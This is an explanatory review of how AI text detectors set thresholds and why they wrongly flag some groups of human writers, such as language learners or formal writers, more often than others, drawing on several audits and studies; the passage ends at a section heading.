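# Unequal error rates across groups in AI text detection, and the choice of thresholds in education and hiring

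## What a detector's score, threshold and recall mean

An AI text detector estimates whether a piece of writing was produced by a person or by a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) lists education, hiring and publishing as fields where detectors now affect decisions about people. A detector works from the text alone, with no record of how it was written, so its result is a statistical guess. It can pass AI-written text as human, or mark an honest writer's own text as AI. Neither error is spread evenly across writers. Explaining why, and what can be done about it, requires a few terms that vendors and researchers use loosely.

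### The two main kinds of detector

The first kind is a classifier trained on labelled examples. Its developers collect texts they know to be human-written or AI-written, and adjust a neural network until its output separates the two. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, describe the commercial detector of that name, which most of them helped to build. Its training data include about 16 million news documents and 8 million web articles, but only 234,000 essays. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes an extra step used for a competing product. The developers pair each human text with a matching AI version, train the classifier, run it over a large pool of human writing, generate AI versions of the texts it wrongly flags, and train again. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) warn in their survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities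 of AI-generated Text Detection*, that the rate of false flags is hard to establish for such classifiers and depends heavily on the training data.

The other kind measures how predictable a text is to a language model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it, and tends to generate likely words. The detector runs a passage through a reference model and checks how likely the actual words were. A common measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, which is low when the text is predictable. DetectGPT makes many small changes to a passage and compares the probability of the original with that of the altered versions, because changes tend to lower the probability of AI text more than that of human text. Binoculars compares the predictions of two related models. None of these methods needs training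 examples to produce a score, although *C-ReD* (2026) notes that users typically still need labelled texts to calibrate it. They can also become less effective as newer AI models appear. When Adam and colleagues tested detectors on text from four recent models, Binoculars, running on the older Llama 2 models, caught 41.9% of the AI essays and 1.8% of the AI-written paper reviews at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. GPTZero caught 99.7% of both at its own built-in setting. GPTZero's developers ran the test, so the exact margin should be treated with some caution, but bias in their favour is unlikely to explain all of a gap that large.

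Detectors based on word probabilities and trained classifiers overlap. *AdaDetectGPT* starts from word probabilities and learns part of its scoring rule from training data. Smirnov argues that trained classifiers rely heavily on typicality, meaning how predictable a text is to a language model, when they score text from an AI model that was not in their training data.

### From score to flag

Both kinds of detector give each text a score, which is higher for text that the detector rates as more machine-written. The vendor or the customer then picks a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores at or above it. *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as a single fixed threshold, often 0.5, for all texts. This is a global threshold, whereas a group threshold applies only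 to one group of writers or one kind of text.

Scores usually run from 0 to 1, but it is safer not to read them as probabilities, and a 0.6 from one product is not comparable to a 0.6 from another. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran four detectors on 1,992 human passages, from restaurant reviews to résumés, and on AI versions of each. One detector, a free classifier built on the language model RoBERTa, gave about 90% of the *human* passages a score of 0.9 or more. For the commercial detector OriginalityAI, the threshold that best separated human from AI novels was 0.0032.

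Adam and colleagues point out a second ambiguity. "50% AI" could mean that the detector classifies half the text as AI-written with certainty, or that it assigns a 50% probability to the whole text being AI-written. GPTZero has a separate "mixed" category for this reason. The definitions below assume the simpler case, in which each text is written entirely by a human or entirely by AI.

### Four outcomes

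Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold processes 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI texts. It flags 10 of the human texts and 750 of the AI texts.

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 10 (false flags) | 990 (correctly left alone) | 1,000 |
| AI-written | 750 (correctly caught) | 250 (missed) | 1,000 |
| Total | 760 | 1,240 | 2,000 |

Three of the figures that matter come from reading along a row:

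- AI recall, the share of AI texts that the detector flags, is 750 out of 1,000, or 75%. Statisticians also call it the true positive rate.
- The false positive rate, the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags, is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%.
- Human recall, the share of human texts that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. It always equals one minus the false positive rate.

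The precision of a flag comes from reading down the first column instead. Of the 760 flagged texts, 750 are AI-written, so precision is 98.7%. This is the number that a teacher or recruiter with a flagged text on the desk actually wants, and it is the one that travels worst from a test to real use, because it depends on the base rate: the share of all submitted texts that are in fact AI-written. In the table the base rate is 50%. In general,

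precision = (base rate × AI recall) ÷ (base rate × AI recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate).

If only 200 of the 2,000 texts are AI-written, the same detector at the same threshold catches 150 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the 1,800 human texts, so precision drops to 89%. If only 20 are AI-written, it catches 15 and wrongly flags about 20 human texts, so precision is 43%. More than half of the flagged texts are then human-written, although the false positive rate is still 1%. A 1% false positive rate therefore does not mean that 1% of flags are wrong.

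Researchers usually test detectors on equal numbers of human and AI texts. Adam and colleagues used 1,000 of each for every kind of English writing they tested, and Jabarian and Imas matched each human passage with one from each AI model. Precision measured on an equal split applies to a setting where half of submissions are AI-written, so a school or employer with a different base rate has to recalculate it.

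### Which recall?

Recall is the share of one class, called the positive class, that a method correctly recognises, so its value depends on which class is chosen. The detector in the table has a recall of 75% if AI text is the positive class and 99% if human text is.

Published work uses "recall" for both AI recall and human recall. Adam and colleagues use it to mean AI recall. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) reports "low recall" for under-represented groups as a main finding, and means low human recall. The clearest practice is that of *MAGE* (2023), a large test collection for detectors, which reports both figures side by side as "HumanRec" and "MachineRec".

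Low AI recall means that the detector misses AI-written text, while low human recall means that it falsely flags people who wrote their own work. Lowering the threshold reduces the first error, and raising it reduces the second. An administrator who takes "low recall for language learners" to mean missed AI text, and lowers the threshold in response, will add to the false accusations that the finding was about. Precision also depends on which class counts as positive (it can be the share of *unflagged* texts that are truly human), and so does the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Readers therefore need to know which class a source treats as positive. If the source does not say, the quickest check is whether the texts used to calculate recall were human or AI-written.

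Averaging a detector's recall on human texts with its recall on AI texts can hide how often it accuses honest writers. *MAGE* asked both ChatGPT and human annotators to say which texts were AI-written, and each averaged about 54.5%. ChatGPT called nearly everything human, so it recognised 97% of human texts but only 12% of AI texts. The annotators recognised 61% and 48%. ChatGPT therefore wrongly flagged 3% of human texts, while the annotators flagged 39%. These results are from 2023 and don't show what current models can do.

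### Moving the threshold

When a fixed detector's threshold drops, it still flags every text it flagged before, along with some new ones. AI recall rises if any of the new ones are AI-written, and the false positive rate rises if any are human-written. Neither rate can fall. Raising the threshold does the reverse, so the detector wrongly flags fewer human-written texts but misses more AI-written ones. On a given set of texts, therefore, no change of threshold can reduce both false positives and missed AI texts.

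The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a point for each possible threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and AI recall on the vertical. The detector in the table has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 75%. A threshold above every score flags nothing and sits at the bottom left corner, while one below every score flags everything and sits at the top right. The curve's shape between those corners depends on separation, which is how far apart the scores of human and AI texts are. The area under the curve summarizes separation as the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. An area of 1 means every AI text scores higher than every human text, and 0.5 means the scores rank them no better than chance.

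*MAGE* gives an example of moving along the curve. It tested a trained classifier on text by GPT-4, a model absent from the training data, and on human text from four unfamiliar sources. At the original threshold, human recall was 52.5% and AI recall was 99.1%. Changing only the threshold raised human recall to 88.8% and lowered AI recall to 84.1%. Per 1,000 texts of each kind, false flags fell from 475 to 112 while missed AI texts rose from 9 to 159, a trade most people would accept. The area under the curve stayed at 0.94 because the detector had not become any better at telling human and AI text apart.

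The effect of raising the threshold depends on the detector. When Jabarian and Imas raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, OriginalityAI's false positive rate fell from 0.27% to 0.11%, but the share of texts by the model Claude Opus 4 that it missed rose from 30% to 42%. GPTZero's false positive rate stayed at 0.71% and its misses barely changed, which implies that very few texts scored between 0.1 and 0.9.

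A detector can also have a large area under the curve and still perform poorly at the threshold in use. OriginalityAI almost always scored Claude Opus 4's novel passages higher than human ones, with an area of 0.9999. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, it missed 37% of that model's texts across all genres. For novels, at least, the ranking was excellent but the usual threshold was in the wrong place. Buyers should ask for the false positive and false negative rates at the threshold they will use, and give those more weight than the area.

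Finally, the curve depends on the texts as well as the detector, so a quoted false positive rate applies only to texts like those it was measured on. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used thresholds that gave 1% false positives on benchmark human text. On web pages that served as human controls, an open version of Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. Those rates are somewhat too high, since any AI text among the control pages counted as an error, but they are well above 1%. The share of AI text that a detector misses also varies, mainly with the AI model that produced the text.

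### The groups in question

Because the rates depend on the texts, anyone with suitable samples can calculate them separately for each group of writers. The early evidence concerned people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes a well-known 2023 experiment with essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Basu and colleagues studied a wider range of groups: English-language learners (ELLs, students officially recorded as still learning English), speakers of African American and Singaporean English, ethnic groups, age groups, disabled students and students from poorer families.

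The samples cover many groups of people but a much narrower range of writing. Those for language learners, ethnic groups, disabled students and poorer students are all persuasive essays from standardised school tests. The age samples come from blogs by people aged 13 to 48, and the dialect samples are mostly social media posts and text messages. None of these collections contains job applications.

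## Why one threshold gives groups different error rates

A global threshold can give groups different error rates because their scores are distributed differently. A group's human and AI texts may both score lower than other groups' texts, or their scores may be closer together. Either pattern can make a detector miss more of the group's AI text, but only the second means that the detector is worse at telling the group's human and AI texts apart.

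### Three groups under one threshold

Suppose a detector's scores for human texts and for AI texts in each group follow bell curves with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The scores can fall outside the range 0 to 1, which makes no difference because only their order matters. In the reference group, human texts average 0 and AI texts average 3. The vendor sets a global threshold of 2.33, which wrongly flags 1% of that group's human texts. In group B, both averages are 0.5 lower. In group C, human texts average 0.5 and AI texts average 2.5.

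The error rates follow from the distance between each average and the threshold. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 − human average)

AI recall = 1 − Φ(2.33 − AI average).

AI recall is therefore 1 − Φ(−0.67), or 75%, in the reference group. Groups B and C have the same AI average as each other, and recall in both is 1 − Φ(−0.17), or 57%. The false positive rate is 1 − Φ(2.83), or 0.2%, in group B and 1 − Φ(1.83), or 3.4%, in group C.

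| | Human average | AI average | Separation | False positive rate | AI recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Group B | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.2% | 57% |
| Group C | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.4% | 57% |

Groups B and C have the same low AI recall for different reasons. Group B's human and AI texts are as far apart in score as the reference group's, and its ROC curve is identical, with an area of 0.98 under it. However, its scores are shifted lower, so the threshold is too high for them. This also gives its honest writers the fewest false flags of any group (2 per 1,000 texts, against 10 in the reference group). Group C's human and AI scores are less separated, and the area under its curve is 0.92. The detector therefore misses more of its AI texts than the reference group's and also wrongly flags more of its human texts (34 per 1,000).

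An auditor who measured only AI recall could not tell these two groups apart. Measuring only the false positive rate can also hide a difference between groups. If both of a group's averages were 0.5 higher than the reference group's, its false positive rate would be 3.4%, the same as group C's, but its AI recall would be 88%.

Smirnov gives a general formula for how a shift in scores affects honest writers. If the reference group's false positive rate is f, and another group's human average is Δ standard deviations higher with the same spread, the second group's rate is 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − f) − Δ), where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With a shift of 0.5, a rate of 10% becomes 22%, 1% becomes 3.4%, and 0.1% becomes 0.5%. A stricter threshold thus narrows the gap in percentage points but widens the ratio, from about two to one to about five to one, so whether it makes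 a detector fairer depends on which measure is used.

### The pull of the largest group

Instead of using one reference group, a vendor might pool human texts from many sources and choose the threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the pool. The pool's false positive rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by how many texts each group contributes. If the reference group supplies 90% of the texts and groups B and C supply 5% each, the threshold is about 2.36, barely above the original 2.33, and group C's false positive rate is still 3.2%. If group C and the reference group each supplied half the pool, the threshold would be about 2.65, with false positive rates of 1.6% for group C and 0.4% for the reference group. Group C's rate would be lower only because the mix of texts in the pool had changed. A small group has a large effect on the threshold only if its scores are far above everyone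 else's.

Setting one threshold on pooled text produces large gaps in error rates in practice. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, scored passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) with a simple measure based on word probabilities. They set the threshold to give 5% false positives on a mix of Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews. At that threshold, 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages were wrongly flagged. *READER* (2026), which introduces a competing detector, found that most existing detectors were less accurate with one global threshold than with a separate threshold for each domain.

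The mix of texts used for calibration therefore matters to any buyer. If a vendor calibrated on a mix like GPTZero's training data, which has a small share of essays, it would in effect set the threshold for news and web pages, and a school would then apply that threshold to essays.

### Text length, unfamiliar styles and imitation

Text length affects the spread of scores as well as their average. Many detectors based on word probabilities average a value over the words in a text, and an average over fewer words is noisier. Scores for passages a quarter as long have about twice the spread. For the reference group in the example, a spread of 2 would raise the false positive rate from 1% to 12% and lower AI recall from 75% to 63%, even if both averages stayed the same.

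Janga and Zhan checked this on real detectors. They set a threshold for Binoculars to give 5% false positives on 200-token passages, and at 10 tokens it wrongly flagged 29%. With a simpler score, the average log-probability per token, the rate fell to 1% instead. Every word is hard for a language model to predict with so little context, so short passages look less machine-like. They also contain much less evidence. On the simpler score, the human and AI averages were about 1.1 spreads apart at 200 tokens and only 0.1 apart at 10. A bell curve fitted the simpler score well but described the tails of Binoculars' scores poorly, so the example above is not a reliable way to estimate a real product's error rates.

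Training data can make a classifier sensitive to length. ChatGPT's answers tend to be longer than human answers to the same prompts. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a review of the field, reports that classifiers trained on such data without a control for length tend to flag longer human texts. The choice of product may therefore affect whether pupils who write short answers or those who write long ones face more false flags.

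Styles that are rare in the training data can cause both problems in the example. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested popular public detectors on Kazakh, an extreme case. One flagged 81% of human passages and tended to score human text *higher* than AI text, with an area under the curve of 0.29. Even with thresholds reset to give 1% false positives on Kazakh development text, none of these detectors caught more than 1.3% of the AI passages. A detector built on the multilingual model mDeBERTa had a milder problem, closer to a shift. Its ranking of texts carried over to new human writing, but the default threshold of 0.5 wrongly flagged 7.6% of human test passages and 10.3% of web text.

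An unfamiliar style can cause false flags even within one language. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, trained a simple word-frequency classifier on Czech newspapers, magazines and books. It wrongly flagged 1% of texts similar to its training data, but 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

The scores of AI texts vary too, because people ask for different kinds of AI text. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) paired literary and blog writing with AI imitations of it. On these pairs, features that usually help to separate human from AI text often indicated the wrong answer, and detectors that relied on them performed worse. In *Who Writes What*, Li and Wan (2025) took 5,138 essays, mostly by Asian learners of English, and had 12 AI models write on the same two topics while imitating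 writers with the same profiles. They set each detector's threshold for 5% false positives overall, but for nearly all the detectors, accuracy still varied with the writer's proficiency and with whether English was a native, second or foreign language. AI texts made up 92% of the collection, so these differences probably reflect missed AI text more than false flags.

Whether a group resembles B or C depends partly on what its members ask AI to write. If people who write informally also ask AI for an informal voice, their human and AI texts may both score lower, as in group B. If they submit a chatbot's default prose instead, only their own writing scores lower on average, and the detector separates it from the AI text unusually well. AI text in a dialect should likewise be less predictable than AI text in standard English, so a detector that relies on predictability should miss more of it.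 In group C, human writing is more predictable than usual and AI text is less predictable than usual.

### The perplexity explanation

Predictable wording, which gives text low perplexity, is the best-known explanation for unequal false positives. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) measured perplexity in two collections of questions and answers, and found that the median for AI text was 0.24 to 0.45 times the median for human text. Perplexity alone separated AI text from human text fairly well, with an area under the curve of about 0.9. Low perplexity is therefore evidence of AI writing, but it also counts against people who write predictably.

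Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) that this happens to language learners. They ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. The researchers suggested that learners use a smaller vocabulary and simpler constructions, which makes their next word easier for a language model to predict.

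To test this, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the essays. When it gave the TOEFL essays more native-sounding wording, their perplexity rose and the false positive rate fell to 12%. When it simplified the wording of the American essays, their perplexity fell and the rate rose from 5% to 57%. The TOEFL result is more convincing. Simplification made the American essays partly AI-written, so the detectors may have flagged some of them because of ChatGPT's involvement. But *Who Wrote This?* (2026) observes that the TOEFL essays also had more AI involvement after the rewrite, and the detectors flagged fewer of them.

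Richer wording makes these detectors less likely to flag human writing, but it also helps AI-written text evade them. Liang and colleagues generated 31 college admission essays with ChatGPT, then had it rewrite them in more literary language. The detectors caught up to 100% of the original essays but at most 13% of the rewritten ones.

### Smirnov's typicality account

Smirnov also holds that predictability drives the scores, but explains how this happens inside a trained classifier and reaches a different conclusion about who suffers most. Developers usually build such a classifier by taking a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tuning it on labelled examples. The model represents each text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Smirnov took models that had not yet been fine-tuned and drew a line from the average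 position of human texts to that of AI texts. A text's place on this line largely reflects how typical it is. Smirnov argues that fine-tuning mostly amplifies differences along this existing line instead of teaching the detector a new boundary between human and AI writing.

The main evidence comes from texts by AI models that were absent from training. On these texts, a simple classifier fitted to the language model before fine-tuning reached an area under the curve of 0.752, against 0.831 for the fully fine-tuned detector. The model therefore had about three quarters of the detector's advantage over chance before fine-tuning. When Smirnov compared only human and AI texts with matching typicality, the area fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on the unseen models' texts but stayed at 0.99 on familiar kinds of text. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the detector something besides typicality, but this helps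 little against a new AI model.

High typicality is weak evidence of AI writing because it answers only half the question. The best possible test would compare how probable a text is from an AI with how probable it is from a human:

likelihood ratio = P(text | AI) ÷ P(text | human).

A detector that measures only predictability roughly estimates how likely an AI would be to write a text, but ignores how likely a human would be to write it. Suppose an AI is 20 times as likely to write a certain polished sentence as a certain awkward one, and a human is too. The two sentences have the same likelihood ratio, so the polish is no evidence of whether an AI or a human wrote the text. The detector still gives the polished sentence a higher predictability score.

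In Smirnov's tests, a score based on each word's rank rated a random formal human text as more machine-like than a random informal one 91% of the time, and plain log-probability did so 68% of the time. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which compare a text's probability with a second quantity and so partly restore the denominator, did not have this bias (33% and 45%). Gradually restoring the denominator to plain log-probability steadily removed the bias but also weakened detection of new AI models. Smirnov argues that any fix involves a similar trade-off.

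The denominator depends on which humans one has in mind. *Who Wrote This?* points out that there is no canonical distribution of human writing. A sentence that is improbable from a teenager in a chat may be ordinary from a lawyer. Even a detector that used the full ratio would misjudge a group whose writing differed from the detector's model of human text.

Two experiments tested whether typicality causes high scores or merely accompanies them. In the first, Smirnov raised an AI model's temperature setting, which makes the model choose less likely words more often. The detector's average score for the output fell from 0.92 to 0.07, and 86 of 100 texts that it had previously caught now passed as human. In the second, a variant that changed temperature and formality separately, typicality mattered 2.6 to 8.6 times as much as formality, depending on the detector. But when the temperature was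 high enough to make the text incoherent, the detector started to flag it again.

In the second experiment, essays by non-native writers received minimal grammar corrections that left the content unchanged. The corrections raised the detector's score by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the increase for fluent native writing. Editing already clean *New York Times* articles left their scores almost unchanged, which suggests that the essays' scores rose because the writing became more typical, not simply because it was edited.

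On this account, the people most at risk of being wrongly flagged are native speakers who write formal, polished prose. Smirnov's main detector gave formal student essays a median score of 0.995 and high-temperature AI text a median of 0.105. At its default threshold, it wrongly flagged 70% of the formal essays and 33.5% of *New York Times* articles. At a threshold that caught 90% of AI texts from familiar sources, it flagged 8% of formal student essays, 7.1% of scientific papers, 0.5% of Reddit posts, and about 0.1% each of learners' exam essays and texts in African American English.

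This ranking depends on the threshold. The detector flagged almost no Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) at the second threshold but 46.5% of it at the default, so a customer who kept the default would also see a serious problem with non-standard English. The sizes of the effects also depend on how Smirnov trained the detectors, which was mainly on a collection of ChatGPT and human answers in which the human answers were informal. Four of six deployed detectors also flagged formal writing too readily, and the same bias appeared in Chinese. The other two deployed detectors did not show it, and the evidence on closed commercial products is limited.

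### Learners and formal native writers

Under both explanations, detectors flag predictable writing more often. The explanations seem to conflict on the effect of improving a learner's English. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, better wording lowered the false positive rate, whereas in Smirnov's, better grammar raised the score.

Al Ali and colleagues suggest that the findings conflict because learners' texts have two features with opposite effects on perplexity. A limited vocabulary lowers it, and grammar mistakes raise it because a language model gives them low probability. In the English essays from the 2023 study, the vocabulary effect was stronger, so the learners' texts were more predictable than the American pupils'. In Czech, where word endings give learners many more chances to make mistakes, their essays were less predictable than native pupils' essays. More advanced learners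 of Czech made fewer mistakes and wrote more predictable text. A ChatGPT rewrite that enriches vocabulary can therefore raise perplexity, while a correction that removes mistakes can lower it.

The comparison groups also differ. Liang and colleagues compared learners with 13- and 14-year-olds, who are native speakers but not polished writers. Learners can be more predictable than eighth-graders but less predictable than formal adult writers. That still leaves a large gap in the error rates, with 61% of learners' essays wrongly flagged in one study and about 0.1% in the other. The detectors, essays and thresholds all differed, and neither figure is a reliable estimate for learners in general.

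Current detectors may not rely on perplexity at all. Al Ali and colleagues compared detector scores with perplexity separately for human and AI texts, and found very weak correlations, averaging 0.2 or less. The commercial detector Plagramme wrongly flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, even though its scores had almost no relation to perplexity. This result is compatible with Smirnov's account, which concerns how typical a text is in the detector's own internal representation. Perplexity calculated by an outside model is only a rough substitute for that, and it stopped predicting the scores of Smirnov's detector once the texts were of equal length. The account is also harder to check on a commercial product, because outsiders cannot see its internal representation.

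In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran a much larger test of the claim that polishing raises scores. They ran 13 public detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers, before and after native speakers at a professional service edited them. Each pair had the same author and content. Among documents from before ChatGPT, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of the classifier released with *MAGE* from 16.7% to 7.6%. Scores based directly on word probabilities tended to rise with the amount of editing, as Smirnov would predict. But Smirnov's grammar experiment concerned trained classifiers, and two of the three trained classifiers in this test gave edited texts lower scores.

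This shows that Smirnov's result does not hold for every classifier and every kind of polishing, but it is not a clean refutation because professional editors change far more than grammar. Fast-DetectGPT's results are also hard to reconcile, since it had no bias against formal writing in Smirnov's tests but flagged more documents after editing. The effects were often small, and the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in score changes. A learner who pays for an editor cannot know in advance whether the edited text will look more or less like AI writing.

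### The group or the conditions of writing

All of this evidence is about differences between texts, which may not come from differences between people. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, suggests that part of the gap between groups may come from the conditions in which each group usually writes. A strict brief, a house style or a website template narrows anyone's choice of words and structure. If language learners mostly write exam essays and native speakers mostly write blogs, comparing the two groups will mix the effect of language background with the effect of writing for an exam.

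Kirichenko tested whether scores change with the writing brief when the origin of the text stays the same. Four AI systems wrote Russian texts for 45 tasks under three kinds of brief: a neutral one, a strict editorial one, and one that told the AI to avoid typical signs of machine writing. Kirichenko then scored the texts with a fixed-weight style index, a trained classifier, a measure of predictability under a language model, and another AI acting as judge. The strict brief raised the index and classifier scores but had no clear effect on the other two after correction for multiple tests. The instruction to avoid signs of machine writing lowered every score except the judge's, which rose. All the effects on the index were small, and they changed direction when Kirichenko left out features such as headings and lists, so formatting had driven much of the result.

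So conditions affect scores, but the size and direction of the effect depend on the detector. Because this comparison used only AI texts, it provides direct evidence about AI recall but no evidence about whether a strict brief leads to false flags for human writers.

In Kirichenko's study, the classifier wrongly flagged a median of 6.6% of formal human texts, about four percentage points more than other human texts. But every formal text was also a scientific paper, so the study cannot separate the effect of formality from that of genre. The human and AI texts also came from different sources. A classifier given only the source of each text typically ranked human and AI texts perfectly, then flagged every human text from a source it had not seen before. The study did not compare groups of writers, so formality is a plausible explanation for gaps between groups, but it has not been tested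 directly.

Other studies partly support this explanation. The TOEFL essays and the American essays in the 2023 experiment differed in the writers' first language and age, the task, and the source of the texts, and any of these could have widened the gap between 61% and 5%. But all the texts in Li and Wan's collection were on the same two topics, and accuracy still varied with proficiency, so different tasks cannot explain all the variation, at least where most of the texts are AI imitations of learners.

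One of the Czech classifiers trained by Al Ali and colleagues wrongly flagged 28% of native pupils' essays and 48% of learners' essays as AI-generated, which looked like a bias against learners. They then noticed that the native pupils' files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces on the page. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the false positive rate for native pupils rose to 58%, ten points above the rate for learners.

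## What audits of detectors have found

In an audit, researchers run a detector on texts of known origin and compare its error rates between groups of writers. Several detectors wrongly flag language learners more often than other writers, but the gap is usually far smaller than the best-known study found, and in one audit language learners were wrongly flagged less often. Almost all of this evidence concerns free, open detectors. Independent researchers have done much less to compare error rates between groups for the commercial products that schools and publishers buy.

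### The TOEFL experiment

The debate began with a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues. On average, the seven detectors they tested wrongly flagged 61% of TOEFL essays and 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. By August 2023, Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023) and Najarro's *Another AI Issue for Schools to Know About* (2023) had reported the result to universities and schools. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) says the finding contributed to calls to ban detectors, but objects that it came from a small dataset.

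The experiment's main weaknesses are that the two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, and that the detectors date from the first months after ChatGPT's release. The small sample matters less. With 91 essays, chance could plausibly move a rate of 61% by about 10 percentage points either way, which leaves most of the 56-point gap. The experiment showed that detectors of that time could be wrong very often about one group of learners, but not how often current products are wrong about learners.

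### Language learners in American schools

BAID, released by Basu and colleagues in 2025, is more than a thousand times larger. It contains 208,166 pairs of texts and covers 41 subgroups. Each pair has a human text and a rewrite of it by GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers, who work for the company behind Grammarly, ran four open detectors at their default thresholds. Desklib, E5-small and Radar are trained classifiers. ZipPy measures how well a text compresses alongside a sample of AI writing, as a substitute for perplexity that takes less computation.

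BAID's headline finding of low recall for under-represented groups refers to human recall, the share of human texts correctly labelled as human. Desklib's results on essays by female students confirm this. Its recall is 0.84 on human texts and 0.99 on AI texts, and its precision on AI texts is 0.86. If 0.84 is human recall, Desklib wrongly flags 16 of every 100 human essays and catches 99 of every 100 AI essays. Its precision should then be 99 ÷ (99 + 16), or 0.86, which matches the reported figure.

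Desklib's human recall was 0.77 for English language learners and 0.85 for other students, so it wrongly flagged 23% of the learners' human-written essays and 15% of the other students'. With about 4,000 essays in each group, chance cannot explain the 8-point gap. The detector would perform poorly at that threshold even without the gap, because it wrongly flagged 15% of essays in the better-treated group.

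The other three detectors add little evidence. Radar's human recall was 0.63 for learners and 0.65 for others. E5-small's results on human texts give a recall of 0.20 for learners and 0.24 for others, but its precision on AI texts implies about 0.31 and 0.19, which reverses the order. ZipPy's figures have the same conflict, probably because of a labelling error. E5-small and ZipPy each flagged more than two-thirds of all the human essays in these groups, so neither is a serious candidate for use in a school.

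The choice of essays alone changed Desklib's human recall nearly as much as ELL status did. Recall was at least 0.89 in every school grade, but only 0.84 for girls and 0.85 for boys. Both breakdowns draw on the same essay collection, but they must contain different essays from it.

In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on school writing. They combined three collections, including the one that BAID used, into 41,743 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. English language learners wrote 10,664 of them. The researchers tested 16 detection systems, some of which are versions of the same detector. They set each system's threshold at the point where its false positive rate equalled the share of AI text it missed on a separate set of 1,000 texts, rather than using the default threshold. The audit of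 groups used only human essays, so it did not measure missed AI text.

The developers of Ghostbuster, one of the detectors tested, had earlier seen worse results on English learners' essays but could not tell whether language or text length was responsible. Stowe and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate how gender, race, ELL status, economic disadvantage, text length and perplexity each relate to wrong flags, holding the others constant. They treated an effect as meaningful if it was statistically significant and accounted for more than 5% of what the regression explained.

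Only 12 of the 64 combinations of detector and characteristic met both conditions. Four of the 12 concerned ELL status, and in all four the detector was more likely to flag learners. Twelve of the 16 detectors gave learners' essays higher average scores, although the difference was often tiny. The largest gaps, of about 0.14 to 0.18, came from Ghostbuster, ZipPy and one version of DeTeCtive. ZipPy and that version of DeTeCtive were among six systems that did worse than chance at telling human essays from AI ones on the researchers' benchmark. A bias in such a detector is real, but the detector is too inaccurate to use on essays even without it.

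If a detector flags learners because their writing is predictable, holding perplexity constant removes part of the gap that the audit is meant to measure. A wrong flag harms a student just as much when predictable wording caused it, so the plain difference in average scores is more relevant to a school. The regression is more useful for finding out why the difference exists.

### One detector, two results

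Both audits tested Desklib, and their results look contradictory. BAID found a gap of 8 percentage points between learners and other students. Stowe and colleagues report a difference of −0.001, calculated as the mean score of the advantaged group minus that of the disadvantaged group, so learners scored very slightly higher. It is unclear whether "score" means the detector's raw score or the share of texts flagged, and only the share flagged would be directly comparable with BAID.

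The thresholds explain part of the difference, because a stricter threshold usually narrows a gap measured in percentage points. On the researchers' benchmark, Desklib's precision was 0.976 and its AI recall was 0.960. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, this implies a false positive rate of about 2.4%, compared with 15% or more in BAID.

The threshold probably does not explain the whole difference. If scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, BAID's rates imply that learners' essays score about 0.3 standard deviations higher than other students'. At a threshold that wrongly flags 2.4% of other students' essays, the rate for learners should then be about 4.6%. That gap of more than 2 percentage points is about 20 times the one Stowe and colleagues found. If their figure refers to raw scores, the threshold cannot explain the difference at all, because raw scores do not depend on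 it.

The remaining disagreement may come from the different samples of essays, or from real scores not following bell curves, but both audits found a difference in the same direction. In the regression, Desklib was significantly more likely to flag English language learners (ELLs) after adjustment for the other factors, but ELL status explained almost none of the variation in its results.

### Race, dialect and income

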